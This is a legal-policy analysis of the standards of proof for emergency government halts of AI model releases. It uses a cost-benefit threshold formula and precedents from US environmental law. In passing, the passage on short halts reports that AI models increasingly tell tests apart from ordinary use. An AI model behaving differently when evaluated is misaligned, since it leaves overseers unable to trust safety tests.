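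The developer would answer that Congress should have to say so plainly before a company loses its product on such evidence. That argument is respectable, but the bill requires "clear and convincing" evidence in suits against auditors, so its drafters knew how to set a higher standard. McCauliff warned that new standards confuse the people who have to apply them. Congress would avoid this confusion by expressly adopting the purchasing rules' definition or by replacing "adequate" with "a preponderance of the".

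The bill sets no standard of proof for the finding itself. Neither does the AI Kill Switch Act, under which the Secretary "determines" that a covered incident has occurred. The omission should matter less in the second bill, because past events are easier to prove than forecasts.

### Arguments for a low, middle or high standard

The case for a low standard rests on two premises. The first is that a dangerous release may be irreversible, because anybody can keep a copy of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) once a company has published them, and a successful attack cannot be undone. The second is that the company holds most of the evidence, so the official cannot learn much more before the release date. If both are true, a demanding standard delays the decision until the harm may already have happened, without making the decision better informed. A standard such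 as reasonable belief lets the official act while the harm may still be preventable.

The premise about hidden evidence is the weaker one, because an official can suspect almost any company of having something in its files. The workers in the overtime case similarly argued that employers should have to meet a higher standard because they control much of the evidence. The U.S. Supreme Court was unpersuaded because workers who sue for discrimination face the same problem under the ordinary standard. A legislature could decide otherwise, but the natural remedy for hidden evidence is a power to obtain it. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, would let the Secretary subpoena documents and testimony.

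Supporters of a low standard can reply that a subpoena may produce nothing within two days. They can also accept the minimum set in the drug case, so that a suspicion about secret files, unsupported by facts, would never be enough. This is a good defence of a short halt, but it weakens with every week the official has had to investigate. That is a reason to consider a standard that rises with the length of the halt.

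Preponderance has the advantage of being familiar. It is the default in civil cases, agencies already use it in formal hearings, and judges in the later survey agreed more closely on its meaning than on that of any other standard. Agencies also impose severe losses under it, as happened to the fund manager in *Steadman*. The deeper justification is that it is fair to both parties, who, as the Supreme Court put it, "share the risk of error in roughly equal fashion".

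Sharing the risk of error equally makes sense if the two possible errors are about equally bad, as they are in a dispute over overtime. But a mistaken halt might cost a company a few weeks' revenue, while a missed emergency might kill thousands of people. If an official had to find under this standard that disaster was coming, one who was 40 percent sure of a catastrophe would have to let the release go ahead.

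The legislature can correct for this by writing the trigger so that the official has to show only that a serious risk exists. The official could then justify a halt under the familiar "more likely than not" standard, even when the catastrophe itself is improbable. This seems the best answer available, but it requires a trigger that defines how large the risk must be, and the FRONTIER Act's term "material" does not.

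Advocates of a high standard usually begin with the size of the loss. A long halt could deprive a developer of much of its income and its lead over competitors, and could disrupt hospitals or businesses that rely on the model. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the Supreme Court required clear and convincing evidence before a state confines somebody for mental illness, and it later required the same before a state permanently ends a parent's rights. But those cases concern the liberty and family life of individuals, and a company whose product is suspended seems closer to the fund manager, who lost his career on a preponderance of the evidence. The Constitution therefore probably does not require the higher standard, although a legislature could still choose it.

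The danger of political misuse is a better reason for a higher standard. An official who wants to punish an unfriendly company can easily find grounds for suspicion, but strong evidence of a dangerous ability is harder to find if the ability does not exist. A dishonest official could still call a weak file "clear and convincing". Staff, members of Congress and judges could check that claim against the standard if they could see the file, but if the evidence stayed secret, the standard would restrain only officials who were already honest.

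Advocates of a higher standard also argue that an early halt on thin evidence would encourage later officials and other governments to do the same. They add that if the halt proved mistaken, Congress might repeal the power before a real emergency came. But a missed emergency would also set a precedent, and the law passed afterward would probably be harsher than anything now proposed.

The most serious problem with a high standard is that the official may never be able to meet it. In *Addington*, the Court refused to require proof beyond a reasonable doubt because psychiatric diagnosis was so uncertain that states might never prove that a patient was dangerous. Forecasts about new AI models are at least as uncertain, so an official may be unable to show that a forecast is even "highly probable." A legislature that wants the protection of a high standard can avoid this problem by applying the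 standard to something easier to prove.

### High standards for modest claims

As with the 10 percent statute, a high standard of proof can be easier to meet than a low one if it applies to a more modest claim. The same can happen when a trigger has several parts, because each part is a more modest claim than the whole. In the weapons case, the FRONTIER Act's trigger has four parts, covering the availability of the help, its usefulness, the scale of the harm and the timing. Suppose the parts are independent and the official is 80 percent sure of each. The chance that all four are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 percent, so the trigger as a whole fails the preponderance standard.

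Suppose a different statute requires clear and convincing evidence, again taken as 75 percent, but only that the model gives accurate advice on making a biological weapon. An official who is 80 percent sure of that can order the halt.

The parts of a real trigger are rarely fully independent. Advice that is hard to find elsewhere, for instance, is more likely to be valuable to someone building a weapon. The probability that all four parts are met would then be above 41 percent, though it could not exceed 80. The larger uncertainty is whether the law requires the official to be sure of each part or of the whole. Judges usually tell civil juries to consider each element of a claim separately, and an official who did that would find all four tests met and could order the halt. A developer would insist that the official be sure of the whole. Neither bill settles the question, though one sentence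 in the statute could do so.

A drafter can also set different standards for different parts of the finding. The official might need clear and convincing evidence of what the model can do, but only a reasonable belief that someone could use it to cause mass casualties. This would require even an official with a political motive to have solid proof of a real ability, without making an honest official prove a forecast. The weakness is that many models may have dangerous abilities that their safeguards keep users from reaching. The official would have to explain why those safeguards were likely to fail, but would need only a reasonable belief on that point.

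## Setting the threshold by the cost of each mistake

If a law permits a halt at, say, a 10 percent chance of disaster, its drafters need a reason for choosing that number. Economists would find one by comparing the harm from a mistaken halt with the harm from a missed emergency.

### Deriving the rule

An official has to choose between halting a model and letting its release go ahead. Four quantities matter:

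- p, the probability of disaster if nobody halts the model;
- L, the harm the disaster would do, in dollars;
- e, the probability that a halt would avert a disaster that was otherwise going to happen;
- C, the cost of the halt to society.

If the release goes ahead, the expected loss is p × L. If the official halts it, society pays C for certain and the disaster may still happen, so the expected loss is C + p × (1 − e) × L. Halting is better if it has the smaller expected loss, which simplifies to:

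p × e × L > C, or p > C / (e × L)

The fraction on the right is the threshold. It rises with the cost of the halt and falls as the disaster gets larger or the halt becomes more effective. Courts weigh probability against severity in a similar way in negligence cases and some environmental cases.

In 1968 the law professor John Kaplan derived a threshold for criminal convictions from the harm done by each of a jury's two possible mistakes. *The Uncertainty of Proof* explains his reasoning that a jury should convict if the probability of guilt times the harm of acquitting a guilty person (Dg) exceeds the probability of innocence times the harm of convicting an innocent one (Di). This is the same as convicting when the probability of guilt is above 1 / (1 + Dg/Di). Someone who thinks a wrongful conviction is nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal should therefore require a 90 percent probability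 of guilt.

Kaplan's formula gives the same threshold for a halt. A mistaken halt costs C, and a missed emergency costs eL − C, because the official lost the chance to avert the disaster but saved the cost of halting. The threshold is therefore 1 / (1 + (eL − C)/C), which simplifies to C / (eL).

Page (1983), in *On the Meaning of the Preponderance Test in Judicial Regulation*, applied this reasoning to chemicals. In his example, an anti-nausea drug is worth $300 million to its users but may cause birth defects costing $1 billion, so the threshold for withdrawing it is a 30 percent probability that it causes them. Wrongly withdrawing the drug costs $300 million, and wrongly leaving it on sale costs $700 million, which is the harm minus the benefit. Page was answering Richard Posner, who had argued that the two mistakes cost about the same in civil cases, which would make 50 percent the right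 threshold. For the drug, the costs are equal only if the harm is exactly twice the benefit. Likewise, requiring that disaster be more likely than not is ideal only if e × L is exactly twice C.

### Matching the harm to the proof

OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). A developer of that size takes in about $5 billion in 45 days, which can serve as an illustrative cost for a halt of that length. The table gives the resulting thresholds, counting each death as a loss of $13 million.

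| Harm if disaster happens | Halt always works (e = 1) | Halt works one time in four (e = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | no probability is enough | no probability is enough |
| $10 billion | 50% | no probability is enough |
| $50 billion | 10% | 40% |
| A million deaths ($13 trillion) | about 0.04% | about 0.15% |

The formula gives 500 percent in the first row, so the halt costs more than the disaster even if the disaster is certain. The last column matters because a halt can easily fail. A rival may release an equally dangerous model the following week, or thieves may already have copied the weights.

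On these figures, a legislature has to choose the minimum harm in the trigger and the standard of proof together. The FRONTIER Act's trigger covers a single incident that kills 51 people, a loss of $663 million on these assumptions. Even if an official proved beyond dispute that such an incident was coming, a $5 billion halt would cost more than it saved, because the break-even point is about 385 deaths. Yet a law that required disaster to be more likely than not would forbid a halt at a 40 percent chance of a million deaths, even though that probability is about a thousand times the threshold in the table.

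Any fixed combination of a risk threshold and a standard of proof has this problem. The "10 percent statute", which requires clear and convincing evidence, can permit a halt when the overall chance of disaster is 7.5 percent. If the halt costs $5 billion, that threshold is right for a disaster causing about $67 billion in harm, but too permissive for smaller disasters and too strict for larger ones.

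A legislature could instead lower the required probability as the potential harm increases. For the same halt costing $5 billion, the trigger might be a 50 percent chance of $10 billion in harm, a 10 percent chance of $50 billion, or a 1 percent chance of $500 billion, equivalent to roughly 40,000 deaths. The FRONTIER Act could adopt this approach by defining "material", which it currently leaves undefined, so that a smaller chance counts as material when the harm is greater.

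The formula also weakens the argument that a halt needs strong proof simply because so much money is at stake. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, points out that multiplying the consequences on both sides by the same factor doesn't change which side is larger. If the halt costs ten times as much and the disaster is ten times as bad, the threshold stays the same.

Critics have long objected to this kind of arithmetic. In *Trial by Mathematics*, Tribe concluded that people had greatly exaggerated the usefulness of mathematical methods, both at trial and in designing trial procedures. An official who multiplied four guesses and reported 9.7 percent would deserve that criticism. But the thresholds in the table differ by a factor of more than a thousand, so even very rough figures can show that one standard will not suit every disaster.

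### Why revenue is a poor measure of cost

The formula should use the loss to society, not the developer's private loss of revenue. If customers switch to a rival's model that is nearly as good, the rival gains most of what the halted company loses. The company also avoids the expense of running the model, and some customers will buy later. Page counted the benefit of the anti-nausea drug as $30 for each of 10 million women, after subtracting the cost of making and selling it, and did not include the manufacturer's sales.

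Revenue can also understate the loss when a model becomes unavailable. Many users would pay more than they are charged, and people on a free plan may value the service highly. A hospital that has built its procedures around a model could lose far more than its subscription fee if the model were suddenly withdrawn. For that reason, stopping a model's release usually causes less loss than withdrawing it six months later.

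These corrections could change the threshold substantially. For a disaster costing $50 billion, it falls from 10 percent to 1 percent if the halt actually costs $500 million, and rises to 40 percent if the halt costs $20 billion. The developer will have the best information about the cost of a halt and a strong incentive to give a high figure, so an official would need an independent estimate, preferably one made before the emergency.

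### When the probability is itself uncertain

Suppose the threshold for ordering a halt is a 10 percent chance of disaster. The official thinks there is a 60 percent likelihood that the chance is 1 percent and a 40 percent likelihood that it is 40 percent. The overall chance is 0.6 × 1 plus 0.4 × 40, or 16.6 percent, which is above the threshold, so the official should order the halt. But a statute that allows a halt only if the chance is "more likely than not" at least 10 percent would forbid it, because the official is only 40 percent sure of that.

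Page showed that this version of the preponderance standard tends to be too lax about hazards when the possible harm is much larger than the benefits. The threshold is then close to zero, so the true probability cannot be much below it but could be far above it. Page still thought it might be worth using this version because judges would find it easier to apply.

An emergency law is likely to face this kind of case, so combining the preponderance standard with a trigger that requires only a serious risk works less well than it first appears. A drafter could tell the official to use the overall chance, or could require only a reasonable belief that the danger exceeds the threshold. An official who is 40 percent sure, on specific grounds, could meet the reasonable-belief standard.

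### Incentives and false alarms

The formula treats a halt as one decision about one model, but developers will change what they build in response to how officials use the power. Kaplow argues that the usual standards of proof largely ignore these effects on behavior. If officials can halt models easily, some developers will add safeguards before release, while others will abandon harmless projects that might look suspicious.

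Kaplow compares decisions about future conduct with medical treatment, where a doctor weighs the benefit if the patient is sick against the side effects if the patient is healthy. An examiner should be surer that an applicant drives safely before licensing them to carry hazardous substances than before granting an ordinary licence. But many of these decisions also affect what people do beforehand. For example, a company may decide not to develop a drug because a regulator might refuse to approve it. Kaplow would consider both kinds of effect when setting the threshold.

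For halts, the correction could raise or lower the threshold. If each halt deterred other developers from harmless work worth $2 billion, its cost would be $7 billion, and the threshold for a $50 billion disaster would rise from 10 to 14 percent. If it instead prompted them to take precautions worth $2 billion, the threshold would fall to 6 percent. Nobody has enough experience with AI halts to say which effect is larger.

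Even a well-chosen threshold can produce many more mistaken halts than missed emergencies. Page imagined 1,000 cases with a threshold of 30 percent. The probability of harm was 10 percent in 300 of them, 40 percent in 500 and 80 percent in 200. A court would act in the 700 cases above the threshold, and could expect to halt 340 harmless models and miss 30 real hazards. On Page's assumptions, no other rule would do less harm overall, but after that many mistaken halts a government would have trouble persuading people to take its next order seriously.

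Kaplan's version of the formula can include that loss of credibility. Suppose every mistaken halt does $10 billion of damage to the government's ability to act in a later emergency, perhaps because Congress might repeal the power. For a $50 billion disaster, a mistaken halt now costs $15 billion and a missed emergency still costs $45 billion, so the threshold rises from 10 to 25 percent. For a disaster that kills a million people, it rises only from about 0.04 to 0.12 percent. Concern about false alarms is therefore a good reason for caution when the possible harm is moderate, but a much weaker one when it is enormous.

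### Short halts that buy information

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve quickly but evidence about their risks is slow to appear. Acting early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. The report attributes the dilemma partly to unreliable tests and partly to developers' control of the information.

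Companies have already faced this kind of decision. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The companies acted without proof of danger, but adding safeguards was a less drastic step than a halt.

A short halt can ease the dilemma by giving the official time to learn more. Suppose that on Monday afternoon, before making any calls, the official sees only a 30 percent chance that the test result is real. If it is real, the chance of a $50 billion disaster is 20 percent, and if it is a fluke, there is no danger. The overall chance of disaster is then 6 percent, which is below the 10 percent threshold for a 45-day halt.

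The official could also order a two-week halt, repeat the test and extend the halt only if the result is confirmed. Assume that the second test is always right and that a full 45-day halt would avert the disaster. The expected losses are:

- release on Wednesday: 6 percent of $50 billion, or $3 billion;
- halt for 45 days: $5 billion;
- halt for two weeks and repeat the test: about $1.6 billion, plus a 30 percent likelihood of paying the remaining $3.4 billion, or about $2.6 billion in all.

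The two-week halt has the lowest expected loss, although the evidence would not justify a 45-day halt. With these figures, the two-week halt is worth ordering whenever the overall chance of disaster is above about 4.7 percent, less than half the threshold for the 45-day halt.

Each extra week of a halt costs about as much as the last, but the official usually learns less from it. This is an argument for a standard of proof that rises with the length of the halt. Reasonable belief might be enough for the first weeks, a preponderance of the evidence for an extension, and clear and convincing evidence for anything longer. Two papers support this approach more broadly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) favours measures that generate evidence, such as access for outside researchers, and *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) proposes that governments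 revise their controls as evidence accumulates. The FRONTIER Act already has 45-day and 90-day stages, to which a drafter could attach different standards.

The argument depends on the halt producing information. The two weeks are wasted if nobody repeats the test or if the second test has the same faults as the first. The latter is a real possibility, since Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from ordinary use. A low initial standard should therefore come with a duty to investigate. A rising standard would also reward a developer that withheld evidence until the official ran out of time, so the statute could pause the deadline while the developer refuses access.

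The case for a short halt is strongest when a release cannot be undone. Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, argues that when a harm is irreversible and regulators know little about it, they should accept a loss now to keep the option of preventing it later. A two-week halt keeps that option open. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, classes the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, because training it may take 10,000 chips or more but a few are enough to run a copy. This applies fully when a company publishes the model's weights. A company that keeps the model on its own servers can withdraw it later, so the option is worth less, although harm done in the meantime may still be permanent.

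### Precaution against catastrophe

Sometimes an official can describe a disaster but has no basis for assigning it a probability. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) discusses what regulators can do in such cases, using AI as one example. If they can establish a range, they may be able to use breakeven analysis. For example, a rule that costs $100 million and brings benefits of at least $150 million is worthwhile wherever in the range the true figure lies. Similarly, an official who knew only that the chance of disaster was between 2 and 20 percent could order a halt if the threshold were 1 percent. If the threshold were 10 percent, the official could not tell from the range whether the chance exceeded it.

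In his 2004 book *Catastrophe*, Posner suggested a related approach, which is to divide the cost of a precaution by the harm it would prevent and ask whether the real probability of that harm is higher or lower than the result. For a $5 billion halt and a million deaths, officials would ask whether the chance exceeds one in 2,600. Many officials could answer that even if they could not give an exact probability.

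If decision-makers cannot estimate the probabilities even roughly, some philosophers and lawyers recommend the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein borrows an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in which one option brings either $100 or a bullet, and the other brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone with no idea of the probabilities would be wise to choose the second. Gardiner limits the rule to realistic threats, and to cases in which people care little about the gains they give up.

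In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, Tokson (2024) argues that AI is a prime example of a technology that calls for this approach, because many experts consider a catastrophe possible and nobody can quantify the risk precisely. He was replying to the computer scientists who write the newsletter *AI Snake Oil*. They hold that the state should not restrict freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, a principle that Tokson says would invalidate many existing laws. He is right that uncertainty alone does not justify inaction, but that does not show that AI meets Gardiner's conditions. People who expect AI to cure diseases care a great deal about the gains a long halt would sacrifice. A two-week halt would sacrifice much less, so it is closer to a case where maximin makes sense.

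There are also psychological and political reasons for precaution, but they support applying the threshold faithfully rather than lowering it. Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, observes that people sometimes underestimate the expected value of catastrophic losses, and that politicians delay when the burdens of acting come now and the benefits much later. An official facing an angry company and an invisible danger would feel the same pressure to delay.

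Critics reply that if the imagined disaster is large enough, almost any halt will pass the test. At $13 million per life, the death of eight billion people would be a loss of about $100 quadrillion, and the threshold probability for a $5 billion halt would be roughly one in 20 million. Nobody can show that the chance of extinction from a new model is lower than that. An official who relied on such a figure could halt any model, including one made by a political enemy.

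The same reasoning can justify leaving every model alone. A halted model might have helped to stop a pandemic, and nobody can show that the chance of this was below one in 20 million either. Sunstein objects more broadly that eliminating one worst case can impose serious risks, create new uncertain ones, or remove the chance of a "miracle". A halt might take away a tool that hospitals use to detect attacks on their networks, or give the lead to a less careful developer. The official must count these dangers as part of C, using the same standard of evidence as for the danger from the model. A legislature can keep the most speculative claims out of both calculations by requiring specific facts that make a danger plausible before its size counts.

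## Environmental laws that allow action before harm is proved

Drafters of an AI law can borrow language from American environmental statutes, which since the 1970s have used a handful of phrases to allow action on an unproved danger. Judges have spent decades deciding how much evidence each phrase requires. The leading case concerned lead in petrol.

### Leaded petrol and the meaning of "endanger"

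Refiners began adding lead to petrol in 1923 because it allowed engines to run at higher compression. By the mid-1970s about 90 percent of American petrol contained lead, and car exhausts supplied about 90 percent of the lead in the air. Nobody disputed that enough lead poisons people, but there was disagreement about how much of the lead in people's bodies came from exhausts, since everybody also took in lead from food and some children ate flakes of old lead paint.

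The Clean Air Act of 1970 let the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restrict a fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". In November 1973 the EPA ordered refiners to reduce the lead in gasoline in steps, to an average of half a gram per gallon by 1979. Manufacturers of lead additives sued. A three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit set the rule aside, but the full court restored it by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976).

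The Ethyl Corporation, which made lead additives, argued that "will endanger" required proof of actual harm. Judge J. Skelly Wright, writing for the majority, replied that something can endanger people without harming them, as when a hurricane threatens a town but misses it. He also noted that Congress had required proof of harm in a neighbouring section of the Act, which covered pollutants that have "an adverse effect" on health, but had chosen the word "endanger" for fuel additives. The majority accepted the EPA's reading that an additive endangers health if it presents "a significant risk of harm".

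Ethyl's fallback argument was that the harm must at least be probable. The majority refused to tie danger to any fixed probability, and held that "a lesser risk of a greater harm" can endanger the public, as can a greater risk of a lesser one. The threshold formula also weighs probability against severity, but it includes the cost of acting, which the majority's definition of danger leaves out. In a footnote, the majority added that a nuclear disaster might be so improbable that regulators need give it little attention, and that a trivial harm might not justify regulation even if it were certain. The majority gave no figures for these limits, but it rejected the idea that severity alone can justify an order.

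The company also argued that lead from exhausts had to be dangerous by itself. The majority let the EPA consider lead from all sources together. If food accounts for 30 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of a person's blood and the air adds another 30, the total of 60 is a clear threat, although neither amount would be on its own. Wright wrote that considering exhaust lead alone would be like measuring the separate effect of the fifteenth sleeping pill in an overdose.

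### The disputed studies

The EPA treated a blood lead level of 40 micrograms as a warning. The Public Health Service regarded 80 as unmistakable poisoning and recommended immediate evaluation of anyone with a level between 50 and 79. The EPA therefore had a rough scale linking the amount of lead in blood to its effects, but it lacked proof of how much of that lead came from the air.

It used three kinds of evidence. Calculations suggested that the air in parts of the largest cities could bring an average person up to 40 micrograms. Surveys found that, within a city, people exposed to more lead in the air had more in their blood. Comparisons between cities showed no such pattern, perhaps because nobody had measured what people ate. Two small laboratory experiments accounted for diet and found that the volunteers absorbed about as much lead from the air as the calculations had predicted.

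The case for protecting children was weaker. City dust contained a lot of lead, about half of children between one and three eat things that are not food, and animals absorb lead from dust. The EPA inferred from these facts that children were swallowing lead from exhausts, and called this a hypothesis. The manufacturers replied that nobody had shown this was happening.

The majority held that the agency did not need one decisive study and could rely on many "inconclusive but suggestive" ones. This reasoning is sound if the studies could go wrong in different ways, as these could. The calculations rested on assumptions, the surveys covered people whose diets were unknown, and the experiments used only a few volunteers, so their agreement strengthened the evidence. Five tests of an AI model by one team using one method would support each other much less.

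*Ethyl* is weaker authority on the standard of proof than people sometimes suppose, because it did not settle how sure the EPA itself had to be. The majority required only a rational basis for the rule and said it need not decide whether a preponderance of the evidence supported the rule. It added that it might also have upheld a decision not to regulate lead.

Judge Malcolm Wilkey, writing for three of the four dissenters, agreed that the EPA could take other sources of lead into account. But he thought it had to show that exhausts added a measurable amount of lead to people's blood and that this added lead caused a significant hazard. He compared the reasoning to a chain that fails if one link is missing. He also rejected the majority's contrast between facts and risks, since even professional gamblers calculate risks from facts. After fifty years of leaded petrol, he argued, the only convincing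 evidence of future harm would be harm that had already occurred.

Like Wilkey, the White House science office, the Interior and Commerce Departments and the health department had criticised the EPA's case. The agency then relied partly on new studies that arrived in the last months before the rule, when a court had given it 30 days to decide. Wilkey complained that outsiders had no real chance to criticise these studies. Judge George MacKinnon, the fourth dissenter, accepted that the statute was strongly precautionary but wanted the danger to have a "demonstrable basis in fact". He would have sent the rule back for the EPA to try again.

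Later evidence supported the majority. The average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than a third between 1976 and 1980 as refiners used less of it, and the US health authorities now recommend follow-up for children at 3.5 micrograms, less than a tenth of the EPA's warning level. One success doesn't show that the majority's approach is usually right. But Wilkey's demand for evidence of past harm, though reasonable for a product with a fifty-year history, would make it impossible to act against a new one. His complaint about late evidence applies more directly to an AI emergency, where nearly all the evidence will be new and perhaps no one outside the government will have examined it.

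### A factory on Lake Superior

A year before *Ethyl*, another appeals court had allowed action on even weaker evidence. A company in Minnesota discharged 67,000 tons of waste from iron ore into Lake Superior each day. The waste contained fibres resembling asbestos, and people in several towns drank the water. Asbestos workers who inhaled fibres had higher rates of cancer, but nobody knew whether swallowing the fibres was dangerous. A study of tissue from long-time residents who had drunk the water found no fibres, and animal experiments were inconclusive.

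After 139 days of trial, a judge ordered Reserve Mining to stop discharging waste into the lake at once, which would have closed its plant. In *Reserve Mining Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975), the Eighth Circuit agreed that the discharge was "endangering" health, based on "an acceptable but unproved medical theory". But it refused to close the plant, because nobody had shown any harm and the danger was not imminent. It gave the company a reasonable time to start dumping its waste on land. According to the Minnesota Supreme Court's *Reserve Mining Co. v. Minnesota Pollution Control Agency*, the deadline for leaving the lake was April 15, 1980, about five years after the Eighth Circuit's decision.

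The Eighth Circuit therefore matched both the required probability and the remedy to the danger. The court in *Ethyl* also upheld a gradual reduction. Neither case is good authority for stopping a product overnight on suggestive evidence, and an order to halt an AI model looks more like the shutdown the Eighth Circuit refused to allow. A legislature that wanted to follow these cases closely would give the official gentler options, such as limiting a release to vetted customers while testing continues.

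### The 1977 wording and greenhouse gases

Congress endorsed *Ethyl* in 1977 by rewriting several sections of the Clean Air Act. The EPA must now regulate new-car emissions that cause or contribute to pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". The old wording was "endangers", so the change explicitly permits the agency to act on a forecast of danger. The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* divides such a finding into two parts, that the pollution meets this standard and that the emissions cause or contribute to it.

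Climate change has been the hardest test of this language. In 2003 the EPA refused to regulate greenhouse gases from cars, partly because it preferred voluntary programmes and did not want to complicate international negotiations. The Supreme Court held in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Clean Air Act, and that the agency had to base its decision on whether they endanger the public. The agency could decline to decide if the science was too uncertain for a reasoned judgment, but it had to say so and could not rely on unrelated policy reasons instead. That duty comes from the word "shall" in the Clean Air Act. The FRONTIER Act uses "may", so a similar lawsuit probably couldn't force the Secretary of Commerce to halt a model.

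In December 2009, the EPA issued its endangerment finding for six greenhouse gases, relying mainly on large assessments of the research by scientific bodies. Industry groups and several states argued that the agency should have specified how much warming or harm counted as dangerous. The D.C. Circuit disagreed in *Coalition for Responsible Regulation v. EPA* (2012). It cited *Ethyl*'s sliding scale and held that the EPA did not have to set a numerical threshold and that some remaining uncertainty did not invalidate the finding.

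The finding survived that attack on its science, but in February 2026 the EPA repealed it on other grounds. The EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* bases the repeal on what it calls the "best reading" of the statute. Taft's *EPA Withdraws Endangerment Finding, Rescinds Vehicle GHG Emission Standards* explains that, under this reading, the Act covers only pollution that harms people "through local or regional exposure", and an "attenuated chain of causation" from a car's exhaust to a changing global climate is not enough. Nashashibi's *EPA Rescinds Motor Vehicle GHG Endangerment Finding, Repeals Federal Emissions Standards* reports that the agency also invoked the major questions doctrine. Under that doctrine, courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a matter of vast economic and political importance.

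The EPA also gave a factual ground, concluding that eliminating all greenhouse gas emissions from American vehicles would make no material difference to climate change, according to the American Public Power Association. This is a claim that regulation would be futile, not that the gases are harmless.

The repeal took effect on April 20, according to the National Law Review's *EPA Pulls Trigger on Greenhouse Gas Regulatory Rollbacks* (2026), but the courts have not yet ruled on whether it is lawful. Opponents filed the first challenge in the D.C. Circuit on February 18, the day the repeal was published. *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (Menton, 2026) reports that the court's April order set deadlines only for preliminary motions, including one to suspend the repeal. On July 29 about 20 states, along with several large cities and environmental groups, asked for a 30-day pause. They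 objected that the EPA had replaced its futility analysis between the proposal and the final rule, using data and methods it had not previously disclosed, according to *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (Menton, 2026). In mid-August the court had still not scheduled written arguments on the main questions, according to Watts Up With That?'s *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), a post on a blog that, like Menton, favours the repeal.

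Drafters of an AI law can learn more from the repeal of the finding than from the sixteen years it stood. A developer could similarly argue that a stranger's crime is too remote from the release of an AI model, and that a halt is futile because rivals will offer the same help. The FRONTIER Act addresses the first argument by covering risks to which the developer's work would "materially contribute", but it does not address the second. Specifying whether the official must show that a halt would reduce the danger would prevent years of argument. Plain statutory language also matters more than it did in 1976, when the D.C. Circuit deferred to the EPA's reading of "will endanger". Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges decide for themselves what such words mean.

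### Benzene and the significant-risk threshold

Under *Ethyl*, an agency could call a risk significant without estimating it. The Supreme Court demanded more in a 1980 case about benzene, which causes leukaemia at high doses. The workplace safety agency, OSHA, had cut the permitted level in air from 10 parts per million to 1. Most of its evidence came from workers exposed to far more than 10. OSHA had assumed that no level of a cancer-causing chemical is safe, and set the limit as low as it thought industry could manage.

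The Supreme Court struck down OSHA's benzene limit in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four justices, concluded that OSHA first had to find that the existing exposure level posed a significant risk. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well see a significant risk in a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol vapour containing 2 percent benzene. OSHA had to show that a significant risk was at least more likely than not, but it did not need anything close to scientific certainty and could rely on cautious assumptions with reputable scientific support.

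These well-known examples offer limited guidance because they leave a gap of a factor of a million between them. They also describe the risk to one person. If 30,000 workers each face a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, about 30 will die. A one-in-a-thousand chance that a model contributes to an attack killing 30,000 people also gives an average of 30 deaths, but the most likely outcome is no deaths and the worst is 30,000. A drafter who borrowed the one-in-a-thousand figure would therefore have to specify the size of the disaster too.

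The better lesson from *Benzene* is that an agency can't presume that a product poses a significant risk because of its category. An official who halted a model merely because its developer had used more than 10^26 operations to train it would repeat OSHA's mistake. The four dissenters thought that the plurality had invented the significant-risk requirement, and that it would leave workers exposed while scientists looked for data that might not exist. They had a point about delay, since OSHA didn't complete the risk assessment and restore the limit of 1 part per million until 1987.

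### Emergency orders in waste and water law

The leaded-petrol and benzene rules took years to write, but Congress has also given the EPA emergency powers, many of which require an "imminent and substantial endangerment". The Eighth Circuit noted in *Reserve Mining* that this phrase requires more danger than "endangering" does. The Clean Water Act's emergency power covers pollution sources that are "presenting" such an endangerment. The main federal waste law covers waste that "may present" one, wording that Congress substituted for "is presenting" in 1980 to make the law easier to use.

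Courts have read "may present" broadly. In a 2006 case about mercury in Maine's Penobscot River, the First Circuit required only a reasonable prospect of a serious, near-term threat, and upheld an order making a chemical company pay for a study of the contamination. Under a drinking-water law with similar wording, the Fourth Circuit upheld an emergency order in 1998 without requiring the EPA to show that anyone was drinking polluted water. But in 2009 the Second Circuit rejected a claim about lead shot at a Connecticut gun club because evidence that people might be exposed to the lead did not establish a serious threat.

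Courts apply "imminent" to the threat rather than the injury, so the word has caused less trouble than might be expected. In *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), a restaurant company had cleaned up oily soil and later sued the land's previous owners for the cost. The Supreme Court held that the waste law didn't apply because the danger had passed by the time the company sued. It explained that a threat must exist now, although its effects may come later.

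That reading supports taking the FRONTIER Act's "present or impending" risk literally, so that it does not matter how soon the first attack would come. The developer would answer that buried waste is dangerous on its own, whereas a model's advice harms nobody until a criminal uses it. The bill's express concern with weapons weakens that answer, because weapons too almost always do harm only after someone decides to use them.

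### Pesticide suspensions

Pesticide law is the closest existing model for an AI halt because it lets an official take a company's product off the market while a slower proceeding continues. The EPA can suspend a pesticide to prevent an "imminent hazard" during the process of permanently cancelling its registration. In a 1972 decision that the D.C. Circuit quoted in *Ethyl*, the test was whether there was a "substantial likelihood" of serious harm during the year or two that cancellation would take. Imminence therefore depends on how long cancellation takes, so no one has to decide in the abstract how soon a harm must be to count as imminent.

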